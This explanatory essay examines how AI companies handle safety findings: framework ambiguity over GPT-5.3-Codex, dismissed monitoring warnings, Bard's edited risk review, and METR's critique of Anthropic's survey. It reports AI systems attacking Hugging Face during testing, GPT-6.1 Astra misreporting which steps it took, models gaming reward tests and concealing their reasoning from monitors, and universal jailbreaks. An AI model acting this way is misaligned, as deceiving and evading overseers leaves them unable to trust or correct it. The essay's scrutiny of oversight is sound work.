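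Both sides rely on the same table in the framework. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's required safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition attached. But in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI associates the danger of a model evading its controls with "a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

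The Midas Project takes the list of safeguards as written, so a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to require them. OpenAI reads the two columns together. It wrote in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability is combined with long-range autonomy, which it did not believe the new model had.

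OpenAI's reading is defensible. The company describes the safeguards as specific to each risk, and it linked the risk that misalignment safeguards address to autonomy. The framework also lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area. Listing it there would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating were already enough.

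The Midas Project's reading seems somewhat better to me as a matter of text, however.

The list of safeguards contains no exception for models without autonomy. OpenAI also suggests that a misalignment report might argue that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This implies that the company would make that argument in the report, where the Safety Advisory Group could assess it, rather than use it as a reason not to write one.

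The ambiguity was real and predated the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but adds "probably", and calls the result of a close reading "confusing". This supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear, but it also weakens the company's defense, because a reader had publicly pointed out the problem ten months before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

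If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and the system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI's staff wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios, which required planning and recovery from errors, and it solved none of them.

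OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. So the group did review the model, but under a reading of the rule that critics reject.

OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied that rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out. For long-range autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as enough reason to go without the safeguards, though it might well have been unable to rule out that ability either. OpenAI did not explain why it treated the two differently. The obvious practical difference is that a precaution on autonomy would have required safeguards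 the company did not have.

OpenAI was fairly open about not having them. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. This narrows the dispute considerably, because if the clause applied and the internal use was large-scale, OpenAI had not met it. The clause covers the company's own use of the model, so the public release hardly matters to this question.

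The disagreement has legal consequences because California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Fines for violations may run into millions of dollars. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project has kept to its position, and its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

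In July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). The attack began inside the company's own testing, which suggests the clause was sensible, but it does not show that OpenAI broke the clause in February with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Warnings that executives declined

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed a warning months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the article, which DT Next republished, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols.

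The Times saw messages between the employees and the executives, so the exchange is fairly well supported. Two employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had brushed them aside or acted too slowly. This broader claim relies more on anonymous sources. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took any security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues, and had slowed some development while it strengthened security in research and testing. His reply, as reported, did not address the two emails. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

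The order of events makes the executives look very bad, but it does not prove that the monitoring would have prevented the attack. The article does not identify the models or tests that the employees had in mind, which may not have been the ones involved, or make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the warning. If an employee asks for more monitoring before every test, one of those requests will eventually turn out to be justified, and journalists are much more likely to hear about that request than about the others.

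Still, the schedule was a poor answer because it addressed only the delay the employees' request would cause, not whether they were right. The executives could have given reasons that an engineer could check, such as that the test machines had no internet connection or that monitoring would begin the following week. Perhaps they did so in other messages. OpenAI later moved towards the employees' view. By the end of September, according to Mother Jones, the company had said it would continue training only after improving its safeguards, including live monitoring of its models.

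The complaint has a precedent in 2024, when some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to hurry the testing of GPT-4o, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Outside security researchers told the Times about a similar reception. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems, and OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The episode had no connection with a release, but it suggests that the company did not always welcome bad news about security.

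OpenAI has also released a model despite bad test results and published its reasons. Before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably bypass a model's safeguards across a range of dangerous requests. Working with earlier models and the monitor that OpenAI planned to use, they found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. With 200 attempts at each forbidden request, its testers succeeded at least once on about 78% of the requests.

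OpenAI judged the six jailbreaks "not blocking", given their nature and the depth of its other safeguards, and promised to fix them. It also argued that jailbreaks in general would be hard to discover and that its systems could still detect and ban people who used them. The institute needed ten hours, which weakens the first argument, at least for skilled attackers. But readers can assess OpenAI's reasoning because it published both the failures and its reasons for proceeding. OpenAI would have to reconsider if people using jailbreaks escaped detection. The two employees who wrote the emails received no comparable explanation that anyone could test later.

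On 24 November 2026, Axios described much wider unease, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, many employees were asking whether the companies' unreleased models had become too powerful for the public. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, some wanted to stop training altogether, and others thought the problems could be fixed. Employees also worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game the tests that reward them, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning and produce explanations designed to satisfy human monitors.

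Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety requirements were now stricter and might delay some launches. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The article notes that Axios did not name the employees or include a response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

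Anthropic's first point is a good one, and the Hugging Face attack supports it, since those models did their damage during a test. But neither company said in its answer what happened to any particular warning. The Axios report is good evidence that staff were worried and disagreed about what to do. However, it includes no dated finding about a named model that an executive then rejected, so it cannot show that either company released a model against its reviewers' advice.

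### What the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra shows

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. According to Mother Jones's summary of the interview, the new model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in telling users which steps it had taken to complete a task. Jain also spoke of the balance between a model that proceeds on its own and one that shows "laziness", the industry's term for taking shortcuts instead of doing a thorough job.

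This case resembles the hypothetical finding about a model that reports a check it never ran, and here the company did not ship the model. It is also a better example of executives using their authority to stop a launch than the August training pause, because OpenAI gave a test result as its reason. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, but it gave up less than if it had cancelled a new product, because the predecessor was already on sale and the company could keep its customers while it worked on the problem.

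However, OpenAI was also facing security and legal problems when it made the decision. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI had apologised that Monday for hacking Australian government websites in June, and that it was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. The New York Times attributed the cancellation to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, a somewhat different reason from Jain's. Both reasons may be true. An outsider can't tell whether the honesty result would have led OpenAI to cancel without the other pressures it faced, and OpenAI's public explanation did not include the size of the decline or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

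There is a more general difficulty. Outsiders heard about this finding because OpenAI acted on it, and they do not know how many similar findings led to no change. Suppose that a company receives n serious findings in a year and acts on each with probability q. Suppose also that it publicises one such decision if it has any to publicise, and handles the others quietly. The probability that the public hears of a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra is then

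1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a careful company acts on 90% of its safety findings and a careless one acts on 10%. With 20 findings each, the careful company is almost certain to have acted on at least one that it can announce, but the careless company has an 88% chance of this too, so such an announcement hardly helps to distinguish them. With only two findings each, the chances are 99% and 19%, so the careful company would be about five times as likely to have an example to announce. Real findings would not be independent of one another, as this calculation assumes, but the value of a single good example still depends heavily on the total number of findings, which OpenAI has not published.

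Leaks overrepresent cases where executives ignored a warning, because employees have less reason to contact a journalist about a warning that led to a week's delay and a fix. Counting the public cases would therefore give a very poor estimate of how often companies listen to their reviewers.

A company can also follow a finding only in part. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the original Astra had reached this level, it paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training, with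 a security response that could interrupt risky activity.

This was arguably more than the rule required, because OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. But other work on the model could continue, and the framework had no finished Critical standard that an outsider could have used to check the new requirements.

### Telling a justified overruling from an unjustified one

An executive who overrules a reviewer may be right. Reviewers make mistakes, may know about only one of several safeguards, and may ask for too many delays if the delays never affect them. It is also unfair to judge the decision only by its outcome. Suppose an evaluator asks for a week's delay to set up monitoring, and the executive refuses after an engineer has confirmed that the test machines have no outside connection. If the model then escapes through a flaw nobody knew about, the refusal may still have been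 reasonable. Refusing only because the launch is on Thursday would be a poor decision even if nothing went wrong.

An outsider would need to see the original warning, with its date and evidence, to tell these cases apart. Summaries tend to hide how specific a warning was. "Monitoring is inadequate" could mean that nobody watches a dangerous test at night, or that an employee would prefer a better dashboard. Based on the published account, the emails at OpenAI could be either.

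The outsider would also need the decision-maker's reasons, in a form that the company cannot revise once the outcome is known. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published its reading of the clause on the day of the release, which is much better than doing so after a complaint. Publishing it in the autumn of 2025, before OpenAI had a model that would benefit, would have been more convincing. The outsider still lacks the lawyer's advice on GPT-4 Turbo and an account of what Microsoft's staff believed about the need for approval of the India test.

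A company's reason for overruling a safety warning is useful only if somebody can check it. For example, the claim that "the other safeguards are strong enough" can be checked if the company names the safeguards, gives their failure rates and states what result would change its decision. Some of this may be too dangerous to publish, but a trusted outsider could read the full version and confirm that the public summary is fair. The outsider should also learn whether the reviewer who raised the warning saw the reasons and still disagreed, because sometimes a short explanation persuades the reviewer and nobody is overruled.

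Finally, the outsider would need to know about the other warnings. A company could report, for example, that its evaluators raised 40 serious concerns in a year, and that executives acted on 30, declined eight with written reasons and left two unanswered. The company would need to keep the same definition of "serious" from year to year, or it could improve its record by relabelling concerns as minor. The totals would not show whether the eight refusals were right, but an investigator would know that there were ten cases to examine and could sensibly start with the two that went unanswered.

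## How review changes the accuracy of safety findings

An executive who rejects a warning may leave its text unchanged, so an investigator can still read it later. But a reviewer who edits the text changes what all later readers see, including the executive. The edit may make the document more accurate by correcting an error or adding context, or less accurate by softening a true finding or adding a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Any of these edits can involve only a few words, which makes them hard for outsiders to tell apart.

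### Telling the changes apart

Suppose evaluators ask 80 people with no scientific training to plan a laboratory procedure. Forty can use a new model, and the other forty have only the internet. The draft reports that 12 people succeeded with the model and 6 without it.

One reviewer checks the answer sheets, finds that a grader passed two plans that should have failed, and corrects the 12 to 10. A colleague adds context by noting that the evaluators had switched off the model's safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably get less help. This affects what readers should infer from the result, but not the result itself. If someone then replaces the numbers with "some participants did modestly better", the finding is softer, because readers can no longer see that the success rates were 25% and 15%.

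Another reviewer might keep both numbers and add, "The model therefore gives novices no meaningful help." With p₁ and p₂ for the success rates and n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The interval runs from −7 to +27 percentage points, so the trial's result is compatible with either no help at all or a large benefit. The added sentence may be true, but a trial with 80 people is too small to establish it.

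A simple test is to show the evaluators the final text and ask whether it still reports what they found. They should accept the corrected count once they see the answer sheets, and would have no reason to object to the note about safeguards. They would probably object to "modestly" and would certainly deny finding that the model gives no meaningful help.

Evaluators' agreement is an imperfect test of whether an edit is a correction, because evaluators can refuse to admit a mistake. The reviewer should therefore show them the evidence for a change, and if they still disagree, the document can include both views. Evaluators also need to look at the whole document, because if a reviewer had deleted a second trial in which the model did much better, the evaluators might still agree with every remaining sentence.

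Risk ratings are harder to judge. An executive may call a risk low when the evaluators think it is moderate. The evaluators measured success rates, but the risk also depends on safeguards and on who can use the model, which the executive may know more about. I think the document is still accurate if it leaves the evaluators' findings unchanged and makes clear to readers that the rating is the executive's and not the evaluators'.

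Evaluators' approval of the text is also weaker evidence of its accuracy if they feel unable to refuse. An evaluator whose manager asks for approval the night before a launch may well give it. Even sincere approval indicates only that the text describes the evaluation faithfully, and the evaluation itself can be badly designed.

### Google's risk assessment of Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on how to land a plane would regularly have led to a crash. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000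 people viewed it.

These were informal impressions. Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, ran the responsible innovation group, which was in charge of upholding the company's AI principles. In March, members of her team submitted a formal risk evaluation in which they wrote that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled this evaluation. The New York Times reported a more specific allegation, that she had removed the reviewers' advice against a launch from the document. Gennai told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not solely hers. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and "escalated the resulting analysis" to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders then approved a limited experimental launch,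 with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

Both sides accept that the team assessed Bard before the launch and identified ways it could do harm, that Gennai intervened after the team had submitted its work, and that Google launched Bard soon afterwards, calling it an experiment. They disagree about whether her changes weakened the assessment and who made the decision.

The two accounts of Gennai's editing could both be true, because she could have corrected a mistaken assumption and added several risks while also deleting the advice not to launch. Senior leaders would then have learned more about how Bard might fail, but not that the people who had studied it thought it unready. Whether the leaders saw the team's advice matters more than how many risks she added, and Gennai's statement to Bloomberg leaves this open.

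It can be reasonable to keep such advice out of a risk assessment. Saying that Bard is not ready goes beyond finding that it could cause harm, because it also involves a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and the leaders could legitimately judge that differently. They may also have planned restrictions that the team had not considered. But a company that wants its reviewers only to describe risks should tell them so before they write, and should exclude advice in favour of launching too. If Gennai removed the advice after the reviewers had written it, they could fairly say that the document no longer reported their conclusion.

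Bloomberg also describes a December 2022 meeting at which Gennai said that Google might have to compromise to release products faster. The company scored products' readiness in several categories. She said that child safety still required 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Lowering a required score is a decision about risk, and the assessment remains accurate as long as nobody changes the reviewers' scores. Critics can still cite her remarks as evidence that she was inclined to let Bard through. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

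Comparing the team's draft with the version that reached the senior leaders would settle most of the dispute, but neither appears to be public. There is good published evidence that reviewers opposed the launch and that Google launched anyway. The claim that Gennai softened their findings is plausible, but it depends on the newspapers' unnamed sources, and she disputes it.

### Anthropic's staff survey

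Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers, among other things, the danger that a model could automate research and development. Such a model might speed up work on weapons or on AI itself, and upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It argued that the model could not yet fully automate the work of AI researchers, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

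Anthropic's automated tests had become little help in ruling out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, too high to rule out equivalence, which Anthropic had decided would require a score below 0.6.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. They considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act in steps). "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," Anthropic wrote. Staff thought the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity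 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR examined the automated R&D section of Anthropic's Risk Report in March and April 2026, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The answer options were a large part of the problem. On the most important question, the lowest probability a participant could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic would have obtained the same unanimous result if all sixteen participants had put the chance at 45%, which is too high to be reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

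METR also doubted that staff could answer well even with better options. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of their estimates of what a model might do with better tools when they had spent little time with it. Anthropic said that staff had drawn partly on their use of versions other than the finished model.

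The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, a higher level in its safety policy, and told participants at the start of the survey that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called both the wording and the small sample minor issues.

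Five of the sixteen participants did not at first choose the "unlikely" answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported in the model's system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. Some of those people may also have misunderstood the question, and checking only the alarming answers can correct only the errors that overstate risk.

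One of the five never directly gave the lower answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet it included them when it wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR said this counted a missing response as a negative one. It proposed the more accurate statement that one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. One answer out of sixteen makes little difference to the risk, but the published sentence overstated the results, and Anthropic could have caught this by showing it to the sixteen participants.

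METR completed two versions of its review on 27 April. It recommends that readers use the original, which covers Anthropic's document as it stood then. The updated version drops the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to fix the sentence. METR also expected Anthropic to restore the word "modest". The survey had described the improvements to the model's scaffolding as "modest", but the public account left the word out, which made staff seem to have ruled out more than they had. According to METR, Anthropic's response consisted of these two wording corrections and the explanations it had given in correspondence. Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism but let METR publish it.

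Copy-editing could not have fixed the criticisms that remain in both versions. METR wanted an explicit argument that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields did. It also pointed out that the harm Anthropic feared does not require full automation. AI progress could still speed up enormously if people chose only the research direction and models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

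### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating an important field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original document.

Someone can reasonably hold both views, because the probability of a claim depends on all the evidence, while an argument can be judged only by the evidence in it. The odds form of Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

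odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the model is capable) / P(evidence if it is not)

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the model has the dangerous ability. The chance of this survey result is 95% if the model lacks the ability and still 60% if it has it, because the options are coarse and the questions favour a reassuring answer. The survey therefore lowers the reader's probability only to about 7%. Months of public use without a credible report of automation are much more informative. If the chance of no such report is 95% for an incapable model and 5% for a capable one, the probability falls from about 7% to about 0.4%.

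These figures are invented, but the order of events is real. Anthropic published its rating in February, before the months of public use. The rating was probably correct, but the published argument for it was inadequate when Anthropic approved it.

Anthropic had reviewed the document internally and shared that review with METR. Why the argument got through isn't known, but one likely reason is that Anthropic's staff used the model heavily and had seen its mistakes. METR found that unpublished material, including examples of those mistakes, was meaningful further evidence of low risk, though not enough to replace the outside evidence. Reviewers who have good private reasons to believe a conclusion may not notice that the reasons on the page are poor. They may also check whether the rating is right, when the person approving the document needs to know whether the survey supports it. A small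 sign of this is that Anthropic first concludes that the limits on the model's abilities are enough to consider the risk "low", and two pages later cites the same limits for "very low".

An inadequate argument for a true conclusion does most of its harm in later assessments. If Anthropic had used the same survey on a model that really could replace a junior researcher, it might have got a similar result, and reviewers who had already accepted the method would have found it awkward to reject. In its next assessment, reported in August, the company said it was seeing signs of acceleration in models' ability to do automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had stronger models by then, so this does not make the February rating of Opus 4.6 wrong, but it does make METR's point about acceleration short of full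 automation look more important.

### Changes after publication

A company can also change a document after publishing the approved version. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 February 2025, originally contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that OpenAI deleted the statement that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model hours later, "for reasons unclear". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that the updated card linked from the launch announcement lacks the line.

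The deletion could have been a correction. "Frontier" usually refers to the most advanced models, and calling the largest model OpenAI had ever built "not a frontier model" was confusing. It could also have been a commercial edit, since the line was an embarrassing way to introduce an expensive new product. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally intended the model to be GPT-5.

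Either way, the deleted line described the model's standing more than it reported a test. In the original card, OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4.5 performed below three of its earlier systems on most of its tests for dangerous abilities, and that the Safety Advisory Group had classified it as medium risk. If those statements remained, the card probably still reported what the evaluators found, so I would not call the deletion a serious loss of accuracy. But OpenAI could have avoided the suspicion by adding one dated line to explain it.

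Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks can matter more, because a framework contains the thresholds against which a company judges its findings. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example from Google DeepMind. One of its thresholds for AI research had been a substantial speed-up over the pace of 2020–2024, with "2x" as the example. The company removed the example and replaced the dates with "historical rates", but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. If evaluators found that a model made research 2.2 times as fast, the old wording would have strongly suggested that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, a reviewer could argue that 2.2 times was not substantial, and the company could publish the opposite conclusion from the same measurement.

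Zhu collected 43 versions of the public frameworks of twelve developers, along with anything the companies had published about their revisions. Seven developers had released more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments (statements that the company would do something) across twelve pairs of successive versions and recorded whether each was unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or new. A change counted as material if it affected something such as what a commitment covered, how binding it was or what would trigger it.

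The next step was to see whether a reader of the company's own account would learn of the change. Zhu called a change announced if the account identified it and its direction, partially announced if it named only the commitment or the general type of commitment, and silent if it did neither. This produces two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

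OpenAI made 42 material changes between the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework and version 2. It announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10, so 57% were not fully announced and 24% were not announced at all. In the beta, OpenAI committed to continue enabling external research and government access. Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned that the commitment had been weakened.

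Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account. Anthropic often did better than its competitors, publishing a redline (a copy with every alteration marked) for five of its seven revisions. It published none for its largest revision, to version 3.0 of its policy, in which 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict measure.

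Zhu also found that companies were more open about improvements. By the strict measure, they were silent on 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) went in the weaker direction. Companies also added 173 commitments. Counting these, the weaker changes make up just under half of the total, so the study does not establish that frameworks became weaker overall.

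The lenient rate is probably more reliable than the strict one. Zhu designed the coding rules, used Anthropic's Claude models to apply them and personally settled the disputes. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed with the final codes 94% of the time on whether an account had at least pointed to a change, but only 76% of the time on whether the change was announced, partially announced or silent. Both rates also fell when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

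Zhu acknowledges that none of this is evidence of deliberate concealment. The people who write a list of changes may simply be proud of what they added. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Companies had also replaced nine framework files without a new version label, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4.5 card. Two of the nine replacements made material changes.

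Anthropic has since openly corrected a finding. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company used its August 2026 risk report to raise its February risk rating from very low to low. Contractors who gave feedback on its models had been using them without the filters that block help with biological weapons, and Anthropic wrote that the February document "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The February evaluators could honestly have said that the original text matched their findings, because nobody had asked them to look at those platforms.

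## How launch dates and review affect timing

A launch date can make safety findings arrive too late in two ways. If executives set the date before testing begins, evaluators may have only days to run their tests, and the people who approve the release may get the results too late to consider them. If the model goes on sale before its system card is ready, customers start using it without knowing what the evaluators found.

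Rushed testing and late documentation don't always occur together. OpenAI published a safety report for its o3 model on the day of release in April 2025, although some testers reportedly had less than a week to test it. Another company might test for months and then publish its report a month late. Outsiders can spot a late report by comparing its date with the model's release date, but they usually learn about rushed testing only from leaks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, would change this by having developers state roughly how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment.

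### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a month its leaders had already chosen. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to the Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers then compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the episode anonymously.

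The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI could have cancelled it. It matters more whether a bad test result could still have changed the launch. A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post some reason to think it could. He said he had seen in April that time would be tight and had raised this with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. By his account, they agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

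The fallback plan was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without committing to the newest version. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a fallback only works if someone has time to recognise an alarming result, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited, though how limited is unknown.

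The representative said the week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and had committed to allowing more time in future.

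The two sides disagree mainly about whether a week was adequate, not about what happened. Even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the article claims that OpenAI skipped a test or missed a particular danger. The representative's answer only partly resolves the disagreement, because a team can complete every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result found on the sixth day.

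### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that o3 might come out the following week, which would give some testers less than a week. GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A person who knew about o3's testing called the new pace "reckless".

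OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of the tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

A simple model shows how much automation would have to achieve. Suppose testers would need τ days on average to find a particular problem, and are equally likely to find it on any day if they haven't found it yet. The probability that they find it within t days is

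1 − e^(−t/τ)

If τ is 60 days, roughly the delay before GPT-4's testers found those capabilities, six months of testing would find the problem 95% of the time and one week would find it only 11% of the time. If automation made testing ten times as fast, a week of testing would find it 69% of the time. Testing would have to be about 26 times as fast for a week to match six months.

Automation could well achieve that for a fixed set of questions, which a computer can put to a model and grade overnight. It helps much less with a danger that nobody has written a test for, because a person has to notice something odd and follow it up. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for outside evaluators. With three weeks or less, they can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old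 ones or repeat failed tests.

The six-month figure may also overstate how much testing the launch version of GPT-4 received. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests on that version only four days before release, so much of the six months probably went into earlier versions. If the Financial Times's sources counted testing on every version of GPT-4 but only on the last version of o3, the comparison exaggerates how much testing time fell.

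This difficulty will recur, because a company that wants to test exactly what it sells has to do some of the testing at the end. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its final round of safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Testing the released version improves accuracy, but it puts important tests just before launch, when a fixed date leaves the least time for them. A company could reduce this conflict by testing early versions thoroughly, repeating the most important tests on the final version, and postponing the launch if the results differ.

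### When a model counts as released

Documentation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of its system card. The release date is often harder to establish than the publication date because companies give different people access to a model at different times.

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the internet and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. Pro subscribers got access immediately, with the cheaper Plus and Team plans to follow (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 25 February, and Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, noted that the tool was reaching Plus subscribers that day. The system card therefore came out 23 days after Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got access, but on the same day that the tool was reaching Plus subscribers, who paid $20.

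Calling a release a "preview" can also make the launch date unclear. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March 2025. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that people could use it through two Google products, with some limits, and that Google said it was making the model widely available to American college students. A release on that scale is hard to describe as a private trial. Sixty British lawmakers later asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

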